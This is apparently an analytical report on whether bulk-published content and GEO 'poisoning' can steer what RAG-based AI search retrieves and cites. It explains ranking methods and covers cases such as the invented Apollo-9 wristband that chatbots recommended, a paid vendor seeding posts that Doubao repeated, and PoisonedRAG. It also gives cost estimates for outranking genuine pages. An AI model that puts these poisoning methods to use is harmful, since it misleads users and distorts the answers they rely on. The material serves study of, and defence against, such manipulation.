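# Mass-produced content and AI search: whether quantity overrides quality in what models retrieve

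## How AI systems find their sources and where quantity can matter

AI search services such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity answer questions in prose and link to web pages that support the answers. Many companies run assistants that do the same with internal files. These systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step adds documents to a language model's prompt and the model writes its answer from that prompt. The documents come from a corpus, which is the collection the system can search, such as a folder of manuals or the indexed web.

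Publishing, meanwhile, has become very cheap. Anyone with a language model can produce bulk content, meaning thousands of similar pages on one subject, and some people do so mainly to influence what search engines and AI systems retrieve. The fear is that these pages will crowd out a few good ones by number alone. Whether that can happen depends on how an AI system gets from a question to an answer.

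### One question, from prompt to citations

Google's model can turn one question into several related searches, which Google calls query fan-out. In its guide for website owners, Google gives the example "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds", which might lead to searches for "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". ChatGPT also rewrites questions, and it can search again after getting the first results. In an example from OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, a researcher asks about new cancer drugs that target CCR8. ChatGPT might first search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then for "CHS-114 conference 2025", a much narrower query that the researcher never typed.

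Some set-ups skip the rewriting. Microsoft offers a fast mode that sends the user's query straight to the search tool. Sometimes the system does not search at all. Google's developer guide describes a step in which Gemini first determines whether a search would improve the answer.

The system looks up each query in an index, a lookup structure that the operator has built from the corpus in advance. A page that is not in the index cannot be retrieved, however good it is. The index returns a pool of candidates, and a ranker scores them for the query and puts them in order. Only the k highest-ranked documents, called the result list or top-k, enter the prompt. A language model, called the answering model, then writes the answer and cites some of these documents.

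Only a few sources remain at the end of the process. The system in *Energy-Efficient On-Device RAG on a Mobile NPU* (2026), which runs on a laptop chip, fetches up to 50 candidates and passes 7 passages to the model. To study ChatGPT, Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations*, replayed several hundred commercial questions through OpenAI's programming interface and counted about 4 queries, 26 consulted pages and 3 cited pages per question. Every page that ChatGPT cited came from one of its own searches, but most of the pages it retrieved went uncited. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) lists several ways a candidate can be dropped after retrieval, including reranking and the limit on how much text fits in the prompt.

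### How a ranker orders the candidates

Three methods do most of the work, often in combination. The simplest counts words. BM25, the standard formula, gives a document credit for each query word it contains, and more credit for rare words than for common ones. Robertson and Zaragoza (2009), in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, give the standard account of it. In the version that *Latent Terms* (2026) gives, put here in simpler symbols, a document's score is a sum with one term for each query word *t*:

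$$\text{score}=\sum_{t} w_t\cdot\frac{(k_1+1)\,c_t}{c_t+k_1 L},\qquad L=(1-b)+b\cdot\frac{\ell}{\bar{\ell}}$$

Here $c_t$ is the number of times the word occurs in the document. *L* adjusts for length, where $\ell$ is the document's length and $\bar{\ell}$ is the corpus average. The rarity weight $w_t$ is usually $\ln\left(1+\frac{N-n+0.5}{n+0.5}\right)$, where *N* is the number of documents and *n* is the number that contain the word. $k_1$ (unrelated to top-k) controls how quickly repeats of a word stop adding to the score, and *b* controls how much length lowers a long document's score.

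Suppose a corpus holds 1,000 gardening pages of equal length, and the query is "remove weeds without chemicals". The system ignores "without" because it is too common. "Chemicals" appears on 50 pages, "weeds" on 200 and "remove" on 300. With the common settings $k_1=1.2$ and $b=0.75$, three invented pages score as follows.

| Page | "chemicals" | "weeds" | "remove" | BM25 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
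| A: a garden club's advice on weeding | 2 times | 3 times | once | 7.84 |
| B: a shop page for a herbicide | never | 10 times | 3 times | 5.05 |
| C: "pull dandelions by hand after rain" | never | never | never | 0 |

Page B repeats "weeds" ten times but still scores lower than A, because ten uses of a word add only about twice as much to the score as one use, and B lacks the rare word. BM25 therefore limits the benefit of repetition within a document, but not across documents. If nine near-duplicates of A are added, with only trivial changes of wording, each scores exactly the same as A. (All ten score about 7.55, slightly less than A did alone, because the copies make the query words less rare.) Every page that ranked below A, including B, moves down nine places even though its content has not changed.

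BM25 gives page C a score of zero, even though it is the most useful of the three for this gardener. Embedding-based ranking is meant for such cases. A neural network separately turns the query and each document into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A document's score is a simple product of its list and the query's. Google has a model of this kind, RankEmbed. According to the notes in the US Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), an exhibit in the antitrust case over Google Search, RankEmbed is extremely fast and does well on common queries but can do poorly on rare ones. An embedding ranker would probably rank page C higher. It would also rank paraphrased copies of page A higher, even if they add no evidence, because they too are close to the query in meaning.

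Many systems run both methods and merge the lists. The raw scores are on different scales, as *CeQe* (2026) points out, so systems commonly merge by rank instead. In reciprocal rank fusion, which the laptop system and the climate-science assistant *CMIP-Forge* (2026) both use, a page scores 1/(60 + its rank) on each list, and the two scores are added. A page that is first on one list and absent from the other gets 0.016, while a page that is twentieth on both gets 0.025 and ranks higher. Fusion therefore favours pages that match the query in both wording and meaning, which is what someone writing pages to target a query would aim for.

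The last method is reranking. A language model, or a smaller related model called a cross-encoder, scores the query and a candidate together. Such a model could detect that page B sells what the gardener wants to avoid. Reranking is slow and expensive, so operators apply it only to a short list. In a passage quoted by Bratseth of the search-software firm Vespa, Perplexity describes using fast word and embedding scorers first and stronger rerankers at the end.

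Like BM25, a reranker that scores one query-page pair at a time doesn't account for duplicates, so two copies of a good page both score well. A model that receives the whole list at once could in principle detect the duplication, but only if the operator has asked for variety.

Anyone investigating a model's sources needs to know which ranker supplies them, because it may not be the one behind public search results. Google grounds Gemini's answers with FastSearch, which draws on RankEmbed. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google FastSearch Is Faster Than Google Search*, which quotes the 2025 court opinion, FastSearch is faster because it retrieves fewer documents than ordinary Search, with some loss of quality. A page's position in a Google search is therefore weak evidence of whether FastSearch retrieves it for Gemini.

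### Where quantity could act

Extra documents can affect an answer at three points in this machinery.

Mass-produced pages can take places on the result list. The list has a fixed length, k, so each one that gets in pushes something else out. Pool share is the fraction of a query's candidates that are bulk content, and exposure share is the fraction of the result list that is. *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026) measured both for machine-written pages, along with their share of cited documents. Query fan-out adds another opening, since a publisher with one page per variant of a question can enter several lists at once. Google treats that practice as spam when its main purpose is to manipulate rankings, and warns that a large number of pages does not make a site better or more relevant. Even if that is so, twenty pages of ordinary relevance can hold more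 places than one page does, without any of them scoring higher because of the others.

Copies can also influence the answering model. If six of the ten documents in the prompt contain the same claim, the model may give it more weight than if only one did, even when all six trace back to one author. Researchers call this repetition bias when the effect is the same whatever the sources behind the claim. Only copies that have already reached the result list can have this effect.

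Web pages can also enter a model's training data. Developers train language models on text from the web, and Google tells site owners that its generative models learn patterns from crawlable pages. A model can then use what it learned without searching. Chen and Koudas found that in 46% of cases where ChatGPT mentioned a brand that the question had not named, none of the cited pages named it either. Training can also affect what ChatGPT retrieves, because it tends to include familiar brands in its search queries.

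The rest of this report focuses mainly on the result list and the prompt. An operator can inspect and change both, and an outsider can at least observe their effects within days. Training data is a slower and less transparent route. Developers seldom disclose it, and outsiders can't easily remove a document from it. Yu and colleagues make the same distinction between the damage done when a model trains on machine-written text and when a search step retrieves it.

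### Number, relevance, accuracy and standing

When mass-produced pages appear in an AI system's answer, one of three factors other than quantity could often explain it just as well, though people tend to assume that quantity is the cause.

Mass-produced pages may rank well because they are more relevant. A page titled "remove weeds without chemicals" suits that query better than a botanist's long survey, and it would rank well even if it were the only one of its kind. The pages may also be accurate, or at least as accurate as their rivals, in which case ranking them highly is not a mistake. Or they may be on a site whose good reputation raises their ranking.

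Google's ranking separates some of these. The US Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), another exhibit from the same case, records two separate scores. Topicality measures how well a document fits a particular query. "Quality", described in the notes as trustworthiness, is largely static and applies mostly to the site, whatever the query. This is close to what this report calls site standing. A site of high standing can still publish a false page, so factual quality needs a separate check. Yu and colleagues did this by having a language model compare every document with a known correct answer, regardless of how the document ranked.

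Even a frequently cited site needs to be checked for trustworthiness. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) points out that a service may repeatedly cite a site that isn't trustworthy, and that some often-cited sites let any new account publish.

The central question is what adding documents changes when relevance, factual quality and site standing are held fixed. In the garden corpus, the nine copies of A matched A on all three, so their number alone displaced page B. In real campaigns, whoever pays for a thousand pages will usually also tune them to likely queries, and may place them on well-regarded sites, so number, relevance and standing all rise together. An experimenter can separate these factors in a private corpus, but nobody can do so completely on the live web.

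The number of sources that agree should sometimes count. Ten laboratories that test a weedkiller independently and agree are better evidence than one, but ten rewrites of one laboratory's press release are no better than the original. Ignoring agreement would discard real information, so AI systems should aim to count independent sources rather than pages.

### The order of work

The operator of a RAG system can log the rewritten queries, the full candidate pool with scores, and the exact prompt, but an outside auditor of a commercial service sees only what the interface returns. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Web search*, OpenAI usually returns the search queries and can supply every URL the model consulted, which is often a longer list than the citations. xAI's guide *Citations* describes a similar full list, which xAI returns by default. Google's interface for Gemini returns the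 queries and the citations but no ranked list. None of the three exposes the candidates that ranked too low to reach the model, so an auditor can often estimate exposure share but can only guess at pool share.

The work goes best in the order in which documents travel, because a clear negative at an early step can save the later ones.

1. Size up the supply. Find out who publishes in bulk on the subject, how much, and at what cost. This establishes whether a flood exists. A large count alone is no evidence that any system retrieves the pages.
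2. Estimate how much of the result list the bulk content takes, for a fixed set of queries that real users would ask. If exposure share is near zero across those queries, the pages are not steering answers through retrieval, however many there are.
3. Test the answering model on its own. Give it result lists in which a claim appears once, then several times, with everything else unchanged. This isolates repetition bias, and it needs no access to a live search index.
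4. Measure the live service, with repeated queries over days or weeks. Only here do the rewriting, the index, the ranker and the model all act together as users meet them. The price is that causes are harder to separate. Chen and Koudas also caution that a programming interface need not behave like the consumer app.
5. Judge public claims, such as a report that some campaign has changed what chatbots tell people. The earlier steps supply the test: a count of published pages is evidence about supply, a citation is evidence about retrieval, and only a comparison with answers produced without the pages can show that the campaign changed anything.
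6. Remove or discount the copies. This is mostly the operator's job, and it can happen in the corpus, in the ranker or in the instructions to the answering model. The measurements from the earlier steps indicate where to start. If copies fill the list, the remedy belongs before or inside the ranker; if a few get through and the model still leans on them, it belongs in the prompt or in the choice of model.

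## Find out who produces content in bulk and what it costs

What people hope to gain from publishing thousands of pages on one subject largely decides which questions they write for. Content farms make their money from advertising, so any question that brings visitors will do. Firms that sell generative engine optimization (GEO), which aims to make a client's material appear in AI-generated answers, write for the questions customers ask shortly before they buy. Political networks want people to hear their version of a war or an election. The Cipher Brief's *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation* treats the war in Ukraine as a live laboratory for GEO. The pro-Russian Pravda network is the best-known political publisher of bulk content.

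Before counting pages, it helps to write down who would gain from a particular answer. The gain can be indirect, and the content may not name those who benefit. In March 2026 a Shanghai hospital complained to the police about a WeChat account that described a stem-cell treatment for kidney disease, supposedly a joint project with the hospital. The Chinese news site Huanqiu reports that the partnership, the trial results and two recovered patients were all invented, and that AI had written the text. The account belonged to a marketing company that wanted to send patients to its clients, which were other hospitals.

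### Farms that live on advertising

The most recent figures on ad-funded content farms come from DoubleVerify, a firm that measures online ads. *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) reports that ad requests to low-quality AI-generated pages rose from 184 million in January 2026 to 834 million in September, about 4.5 times as many.

An ad request is a call that a web page makes to an advertising system to fill an empty slot when the page loads in a visitor's browser. One visit to a page with eight slots can make eight requests, and more if the slots refresh while the visitor reads. The total rises with the number of visits, slots, bots posing as visitors, and sites that DoubleVerify has identified as slop, so it is not a count of pages, people or ads shown.

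The 834 million figure is even weaker evidence about AI search, because a crawler that fetches only a page's text normally makes no ad request. A page could be used in a thousand chatbot answers without adding to the figure, or add a great deal to it without any AI system ever retrieving the page. Ad requests therefore can't establish the link between the growth and GEO that the article's headline makes.

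DoubleVerify also counted more than five times as many sites in the second quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, while traffic to them quadrupled. If both figures are right, average traffic per site fell by about a fifth or more, as one would expect when sites are so cheap that operators keep adding them. In Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026), DoubleVerify described a single group with over 200 sites built from templated prompts, which the group had left visible in the sites' code. Treating each site as a separate publisher would count this one group more than 200 times.

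Some content farms don't depend on search for their visitors, so they can make money even if their pages rank poorly. Digiday's *AI ‘girlfriend ads’ are fueling a new wave of MFA sites* describes networks of made-for-advertising (MFA) sites that buy ads to attract people, then send them to paid search results and AI-written pages full of other companies' ads. These networks drew over 2 million visits a month in early 2026, and DoubleVerify estimated that one of them could earn low hundreds of thousands of dollars a year.

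In February 2026, several carmakers complained of a stream of false stories about collapsing sales and burning batteries. Shanghai police traced the stories to two people, Liang and Guo, and arrested both in March. Huanqiu reports that they ran about 4,000 accounts, had AI tools rewrite other people's articles, and published more than 700,000 pieces. They earned over 80,000 yuan from bonuses that platforms pay new users for original writing. Internet Info Agency (2026) adds that they used five computers and three virtual servers, could produce over 100 articles in five minutes, and drew 80 million views.

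By those numbers, the pair earned less than two US cents per article (at about 6.9 yuan to the dollar), or one yuan per thousand views, and the average article had about 114 readers. At 100 articles every five minutes, the whole output needed about 24 days of machine time. Nobody could have run this business with human writers. The police account mentions only attention and platform bonuses, not a client or a plan to influence chatbots. Even so, until the platforms removed the articles, they could have become candidates for retrieval whenever an AI system searched for news of those carmakers.

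### What GEO firms sell

Companies use honest GEO to make accurate information about themselves easier for AI systems to find. The same sellers often also offer a dishonest form, which the Chinese press calls "AI poisoning".

*一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), a Beijing Youth Daily investigation, describes the buyers. Many are small or new brands that can't afford large advertising campaigns and that AI systems would be unlikely to mention unprompted. Health products, physiotherapy devices, functional appliances and cosmetics are common because margins are high and industry standards are immature. Buyers typically target questions such as which blood-pressure monitor is worth buying or which company gives the most reliable service. These questions are worth investigating because a seller gains directly from the answer and the asker may never see the competing pages.

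GEO firms also target investors' questions. The AI-generated summary published with Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) cites a GEO executive as saying that listed companies and their advisers meet GEO firms before earnings releases to shape what chatbots will tell investors. The service costs about 50,000 yuan (roughly $7,200) a quarter, and sellers guarantee that 80% to 90% of investors who ask about a company's earnings will see the client's version.

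Liu and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai surveyed the market between January 2025 and March 2026. They found 13 providers, five for English-speaking markets and eight for China, two of which they class as adjacent to GEO. Advertised entry prices ran from $29 to $2,500 a month for the English-market firms, and from $280 a year to $1,130 a month for the Chinese ones. China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026) lists a similar range for packages on Chinese shopping sites, from 3,600 to 32,800 yuan ($520 to $4,765) for three months.

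A subscription price is a poor guide to how many pages a firm publishes, because much of the trade is monitoring, in which the seller asks chatbots about the client and reports their answers. A company can pay $29 a month just to track its mentions. Most of the 13 sellers offered monitoring, and most wrote or rewrote material. Far fewer advertised posting it across many sites. The paper's text puts the number at three, but its table shows six, all of them Chinese-market firms.

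#### One purchase for $14

Liu and colleagues then bought one vendor's cheapest option. They invented an imaging technique, checked that neither AI services nor search engines had any information about it, and gave the vendor material containing markers. Markers are distinctive invented phrases or numbers that reveal an answer's source when they appear in it. Within 28 minutes of confirming payment, the vendor had put up 13 public posts on five platforms. An hour later, Doubao, the chatbot of the Chinese company ByteDance, cited one of the posts and repeated markers in its answer.

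At $14 for 13 posts, each post costs about $1.08. At that rate, twenty posts for each of fifty questions would cost $1,077, less than half the monthly fee of the most expensive firm in the survey.

One purchase is not enough to estimate a success rate. Treated as one success in one attempt, it gives a standard exact 95% interval of 2.5% to 100% for the true rate, and even that assumes the vendor and topic were drawn at random. The team had chosen the topic so that the posts would have no rivals. This made it a data void, a query with so little reliable material available that whatever someone has published gets retrieved. Doubao also needed only one of the posts, so the purchase doesn't show whether the other twelve helped. The team's separate posting experiments provide more direct evidence on that because they varied the number of posts.

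Setting this price beside the other known sums gives a rough idea of where the money goes.

| Case | Known sum | Per page |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai articles about carmakers | over 80,000 yuan earned on over 700,000 articles | under $0.02 earned |
| Purchase by Liu and colleagues | $14 paid for 13 posts | $1.08 paid |
| Websites that sell space for articles, according to a GEO software operator | "tens of yuan" charged per article | several dollars paid |

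These cases differ too much to compare precisely. Still, text that earns two cents must cost less than that to write, so most of the dollar or more that a buyer pays probably covers the place where the text appears, the labour of posting it, and the vendor's margin. An investigator estimating a campaign's cost should price the placements and treat the writing as nearly free.

#### How far to trust the sellers' numbers

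In May 2026 market inspectors in Beijing visited Baifu, a company that sells GEO. *虚假宣传GEO服务，自己制作牌匾送自己，百付科技被市监部门罚款5万元* (杨, 2026) reports that the company's website claimed a 49% market share, a 99% renewal rate and twenty success stories. Baifu had provided GEO services to only 27 businesses, had no contract with four of them, and could not document results for any. It had adapted the figures from competitors' publicity and spread them through media brokers to improve its position in AI answers. The regulator fined it 50,000 yuan. Baifu accepted the penalty but said the case concerned only its publicity, and that it had served over a thousand clients since 2017.

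Even an honest seller may have little proof that its posts worked. According to the Beijing Youth Daily, a provider asks a chatbot the same question before and after the work, and regards the job as basically done if the client's brand was missing from the first answer but appears in the second. But chatbots give different answers to the same question, and their indexes change for many reasons, so this comparison can't show that the posts caused the difference.

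Market forecasts are no better for estimating the supply of content for a particular query. Yicai Global's *China's Annual CCTV Consumer Rights Show Uncovers AI Ad Tricks* cites the research firm iiMedia, which put China's GEO market at 34.9 billion yuan in 2025 and forecast 633.8 billion ($91.9 billion) by 2030. The Caixin summary cites Global Info Research, which expects the GEO market to reach $7.3 billion by 2031. The iiMedia forecast is more than twelve times larger, though it covers only China, so the two firms presumably count different things.

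### The wristband that did not exist

The best-known demonstration of the trade comes from the consumer-rights programme that the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV airs every 15 March. Huanqiu's *3·15晚会丨AI大模型遭“投毒”* carries the text of the 2026 report. An industry insider bought a program called the Liqing GEO Optimization System from an online shop and invented a smart wristband, the Apollo-9, with "quantum entanglement sensing" and "black hole-level battery life". The software wrote more than ten promotional articles, and he published two. Two hours later he asked a chatbot about the Apollo-9 by name. It described the wristband, including its invented features, using one of the articles he had published that morning as its source.

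Over the next three days he published eleven more, disguised as reviews and industry rankings. He then asked for smart health wristband recommendations without naming the product, and two chatbots placed the Apollo-9 near the top.

A single page was enough when the question named the Apollo-9, because the name was a data void. The general question comes closer to the feared case, in which quantity crowds out better material, because real products were competing for the answer. But the insider didn't first ask it with only one or two articles online, so one invented ranking might have worked as well as eleven pieces. The text also doesn't give the number of chatbots he tried or the number of attempts.

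Retellings of the broadcast have blurred these details. Cheng (2026), in *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*, says that the broadcaster's own reporters invented the product and that chatbots recommended it within hours of more than a dozen articles going up. The price of the software is less certain. The blogger aritang gives it as 39.9 yuan (about $6), as do two articles posted on the portal Sina on 15 August, ten seconds apart and under different account names. Both Sina articles credit CCTV. One of them, by 楼下便利店 (2026), *AI投毒产业链揭秘*, carries a note that AI wrote it, and the other, by 机型向导录 (2026), *AI投毒产业链如何批量制造谣言*, opens in almost the same words. The text of the broadcast gives no price, though one may have appeared on screen. A person or an answering model that found all three pages might count three sources for the figure, though it has at most one.

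The AI companies' replies did not resolve the main issue. Cheng reports that ByteDance called Doubao unaffected by such systems, which is hard to reconcile with the Fudan team's purchase. Alibaba said the core reasoning of its Qwen model was unaffected. That may well be true, but a model can reason well from false pages that a search step has put into its prompt. The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026) found that some users still got the recommendation a day after the broadcast, although most chatbots later recognised that the wristband wasn't real.

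China's market regulator announced enforcement action the next day, according to Zhang (2026) in *Chinese Watchdogs Vow to Crack Down on Consumer Rights Breaches*. On 21 April the Ministry of State Security published a warning, summarised by the CCTV reporter 王 (2026) in *污染数据、操控榜单 你信任的AI可能已被“投毒”!*. The ministry described a supply chain that runs from software development and account registration to mass posting, partly across borders, and said that hostile foreign forces might use GEO to spread political rumours. It named no such campaign and gave no figures, so the warning shows official concern but doesn't help estimate supply. China Media Project places the warning in a longer tradition of officials describing new media as contamination and using real consumer harm to justify wider political control.

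The trade continued after the publicity. In June, the Beijing Youth Daily found that more people knew of the business than before, and that sellers had stopped talking about influencing answers and instead used phrases such as "source management".

### Who polices bulk content

Google's main rule on bulk content dates from March 2024. *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) defines "scaled content abuse" as generating many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings and not to help users. An older policy covered automatically generated content; the new one applies whether software, people or both wrote the pages. Google can rank an offending site lower or remove it from results. The rule depends on the pages' purpose and usefulness, not their number alone, so a shop with 100,000 genuine product pages complies, while a few hundred doorway pages may break it.

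Google's current policy page lists examples that match the farms described above, such as spreading pages over several sites to hide their scale, or republishing other people's text with synonyms swapped in. A separate rule covers outside material placed on a well-regarded site mainly to benefit from its reputation. In the European Economic Area, Google doesn't apply manual penalties under this rule and may instead rank that part of the site independently of the rest, so an auditor in Paris and one in New York could see different results for the same query.

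In May 2026 Google added attempts to manipulate "generative AI responses in Google Search" to its definition of spam. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* dates the change to 15 May and quotes Google's changelog, which describes it as a clarification. The rules stayed the same, and they don't apply to other companies' services, such as ChatGPT or Doubao.

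There is little evidence on enforcement. Google said its March 2024 update would show less content made to attract clicks, but gave no figure for the effect in its announcement to site owners. Practical Ecommerce's *Google Spam Policies, Explained* reported widespread manual penalties that month against sites with excessive AI-generated and low-grade content. So Google did act at the start, but the penalties are weak evidence of how much bulk content remained. Search Engine Roundtable notes that another spam update finished rolling out in June 2026. DoubleVerify's figures suggest that people kept building farms despite these measures, although farms that buy visitors through ads lose less from a lower search ranking.

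Cheng reports that China had no regulation specific to GEO at the time of the broadcast. Its authorities have since relied mostly on general law. Police detained Liang and Guo on suspicion of illegal business operations, a charge that an individual can face once illicit income reaches 20,000 yuan. GEO firms have mostly received fines. IT之家's *给AI植入广告涉“虚假宣传”，深圳一家GEO服务商被市场监管局处以5万元罚款* (2026) reports that in October the Shenzhen regulator fined a small provider 50,000 yuan for inventing rankings in bulk. The fine matches Baifu's and is unlikely to deter a busy seller, since the investor service in Caixin's report charges a single client that much for one quarter.

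Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that a national campaign removed 5.61 million items and acted against 49,000 accounts, but its targets included face-swapping, vulgar material and harm to minors, and Xinhua gives no separate count for GEO. The rules written specifically for GEO are voluntary standards on visibility metrics, contracts, pricing and manipulation, according to Pentzek's *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal* (2026). DeepSeek said on 17 October that its new search service would filter out GEO manipulation and low-quality AI content, though 寻空's *留给GEO的时间不多了 AI推荐需更可信* (2026) points out that announcing a filter does not mean it can recognise every manipulation.

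Publishing the same thing many times isn't illegal in itself. The competition-law scholars 陈 and 朱 (2026) argue in *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界* that legality in China depends on whether the content is true, whether readers can recognise it as advertising, and whether it misleads consumers or harms fair competition. An invented ranking can count as false advertising even if no AI system ever cites it. It is much harder to prove that a seller has disrupted an AI service. The scholars would want posting logs and repeated tests over time, because a single AI answer can't establish that the posts had any effect.

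## Estimate how much of the result list bulk content can take

The 700,000 articles from the Shanghai case could affect an AI system's answers only if some of them reached a result list. As a baseline, suppose the ranker scores bulk and genuine pages alike, and a query has 30 candidates, 20 of them bulk, for a list of ten places. Each candidate then has a one-in-three chance of a place, so bulk pages take 6.7 of the ten places on average, or 67%, the same as their share of the candidates.

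In the neutral baseline, exposure share equals pool share. A higher exposure share means the ranker favours something about the bulk pages, and a lower one means it favours the others. If two-thirds of the pool is bulk content, a random draw would on average produce a list that is two-thirds bulk, so a list with that share is not evidence that the ranker favours bulk pages.

One query is too few to judge by. In this example, chance alone gives a standard deviation of 1.2 places, so five or eight bulk pages on a single list would be unremarkable. An average over a few hundred queries is more reliable, but it helps to keep the results for each query too, because bulk content can completely fill a few lists even when the average is 50%.

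The baseline also depends on which documents are in the pool. If BM25 fetches 50 candidates and a language model reranks them, the share of bulk content in those 50 already depends on how BM25 ranks it. Comparing the final list with the 50 candidates therefore tests only the reranker. Testing the whole pipeline requires comparing the final list with every on-topic document in the corpus.

### Synthetic pages in a small pool

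Yu and colleagues ran the most direct test of the baseline. They took 1,000 questions from MS MARCO, a collection of web search questions with human-checked answers, and fetched ten web pages for each from Google's top results. They then added synthetic pages one at a time, up to 20 per question, and counted how many ranked in the top ten. They tested two rankers, BM25 and GPT-5-nano, a small, cheap OpenAI model that also wrote the synthetic pages.

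The team used the model to make two kinds of page. For the well-made pages, the model merged several of the original pages into a new article and included their distinctive keywords. For the misleading pages, it wrote clickbait without using the originals, then replaced names and numbers with plausible but wrong ones. The table shows each kind's share of the result list.

| Synthetic pages added | Pool share | Well-made, BM25 | Well-made, language model | Misleading, BM25 | Misleading, language model |
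|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 43% | 45% | 14% | 0.02% |
| 10 | 50% | 68% | 76% | 24% | 0.01% |
| 20 | 67% | 81% | 80% | 19% | 0.09% |

Well-made pages beat the baseline throughout. Five of them could fill at most half the list, so 43% and 45% are close to the maximum. With 20 in the pool, a synthetic page had a 40% chance of a place under BM25, about twice the 19% chance for an original page. The paper's text describes exposure under the language model as consistently higher than under BM25, but by the last round it was slightly lower. Under the language model, the second ten pages raised the synthetic pages' total only from 7.6 places to 8.0.

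The 81% isn't evidence that quantity overrides quality, because relevance and accuracy rose along with the number of pages. The synthetic pages had the keywords, and a stronger model, GPT-5-mini, judged 66.8% of the well-made ones correct, against 51.7% of the originals. The experiment doesn't show how much relevance and accuracy each contributed to the excess over 67%. It does show that cheap rewriting can produce pages that rank above Google's own top results in two quite different rankers.

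The accuracy of the final answers hardly changed. It went from 68.2% to 67.7% with BM25 and from 68.4% to 70.2% with the language model, and sampling error on 1,000 questions is about 1.5 points. This is only limited reassurance, because if the listed pages were typical of their kind, the share of correct pages on the BM25 list had risen from 52% to about 64%, so a drop in accuracy was unlikely. The listed pages were also less independent, since most were now rewrites of the same ten pages.

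Misleading pages did far worse than the baseline. Twenty of them took fewer than two places from ten originals under BM25, and about nine places in a thousand lists under the language model. Relevance surely explains some of the gap, since the model wrote these pages without seeing the originals. The label "misleading" is also loose, because the judge still found 38.4% of them correct.

The fall from 24% to 19% under BM25 is odd. If scores stay fixed, adding a misleading page can't reduce the number of misleading pages on the list, because the new page either misses the list or replaces the last page on it. The scores must have changed. Yu and colleagues don't explain the drop, but BM25's rarity weights are a plausible cause if the team recalculated them each round, because 20 similar pages in a pool of 30 make their shared words common, which lowers the weight of those words. A large corpus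 would weaken that effect, so it isn't a reliable limit on bulk content.

The small pools also matter because the list held a third of all candidates in the final round, whereas a real search engine keeps a tiny fraction, and stricter selection magnifies small differences in average score. Suppose half the candidates are bulk pages, and their scores follow the same bell curve as the others' but average half a standard deviation higher. Bulk pages would then make up 63% of the top third of candidates and 85% of the top thousandth. If they averaged half a standard deviation lower, those shares would fall to 37% and 15%. The same preferences could therefore produce more extreme results on the live web than Yu and colleagues measured, in either direction.

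### How far volume can make up for lower relevance

Someone whose pages are individually worse than the competition might hope that one of thousands will score well by luck. How much luck can volume buy? Assume that each page's score is an independent draw from a normal distribution (the bell curve). The expected best of *n* draws, in standard deviations above the average, is

$$E_n=n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

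where $\varphi$ is the height of the bell curve at *x* and $\Phi$ is the fraction of the curve below *x*. This is the case for the highest draw of a general formula in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022). It gives about 2.5 for 100 pages, 3.9 for 10,000 and 4.9 for 1,000,000. Going from 10,000 pages to a million therefore raises the best score by one standard deviation. Improving every page by one standard deviation would achieve the same with no extra pages.

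A result list has several places, so the number of bulk pages that outscore a genuine page matters as well as the best bulk score. That number grows in direct proportion to the number of bulk pages published. The next table shows how many a publisher needs before ten can be expected to outrank one good page, and what they would cost at the $1.08 a post that the Fudan team paid.

| Good page's lead over the average bulk page | Bulk pages needed | Cost at $1.08 each |
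|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 440 | $475 |
| 3 standard deviations | 7,400 | $8,000 |
| 4 standard deviations | 316,000 | $341,000 |
| 5 standard deviations | 35 million | $38 million |

Many companies could afford to publish enough pages to beat a moderately better page, but the cost soon becomes prohibitive against a much better one. Each additional standard deviation in the better page's lead multiplies the cost by a larger factor than the one before, so it makes sense for publishers to spend money on relevance first.

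Exact copies share one score, so either all of them outrank a given rival or none do. For example, ten genuine pages and 20 copies of one bulk page might compete for a ten-place list, with each of the 11 distinct texts equally likely to score highest. The copies would then be equally likely to take any number of places from zero to ten, averaging 50% of the list. Twenty different bulk pages, scored independently, would average 67%, and their share would be more predictable.

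Rewrites of one source fall in between. If three quarters of the variation in their scores comes from what they have in common, the best of a million rewrites is expected to score 2.4 standard deviations above the average, slightly less than the best of 100 independent pages. The main reason to distrust raw page counts is that a million pages from one template may amount to very few independent attempts.

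The model's bell curve is wrong at both ends, because BM25 scores stop at zero and level off at the top. If exceptionally high scores are more common than the curve predicts, volume helps more than the table indicates. Publishers also target specific queries and can drop pages that fail, so their pages aren't random draws. But search engines weigh a site's standing, partly through links, and may never index most of the pages, which would make volume less effective. The table is useful for showing how steeply the requirement rises, but it would be a poor way to estimate what a particular campaign would require.

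*Information Retrieval in the Age of Generative AI* (Garetto, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) makes a different assumption. It models how answers to a new question spread, and treats an answer's strength as its share of all the copies in a system, adjusted for how well people and algorithms favour quality. An answer with a hundred times as many copies as a rival then has about a hundred times the weight. This is closer to the neutral baseline and suits a data void. In the study's data from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, good answers took considerable time to appear, so early copies may face little competition.

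### A few tailored texts among millions

A publisher who knows the question in advance does not need to publish in bulk. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) added five texts per question to a corpus of 2,681,468. Each text matched one question and stated a wrong answer that the team had chosen. The team wrote the texts without access to the search component. On questions from Natural Questions, which the system answered from Wikipedia, PaLM 2 gave the chosen wrong answer 97% of the time.

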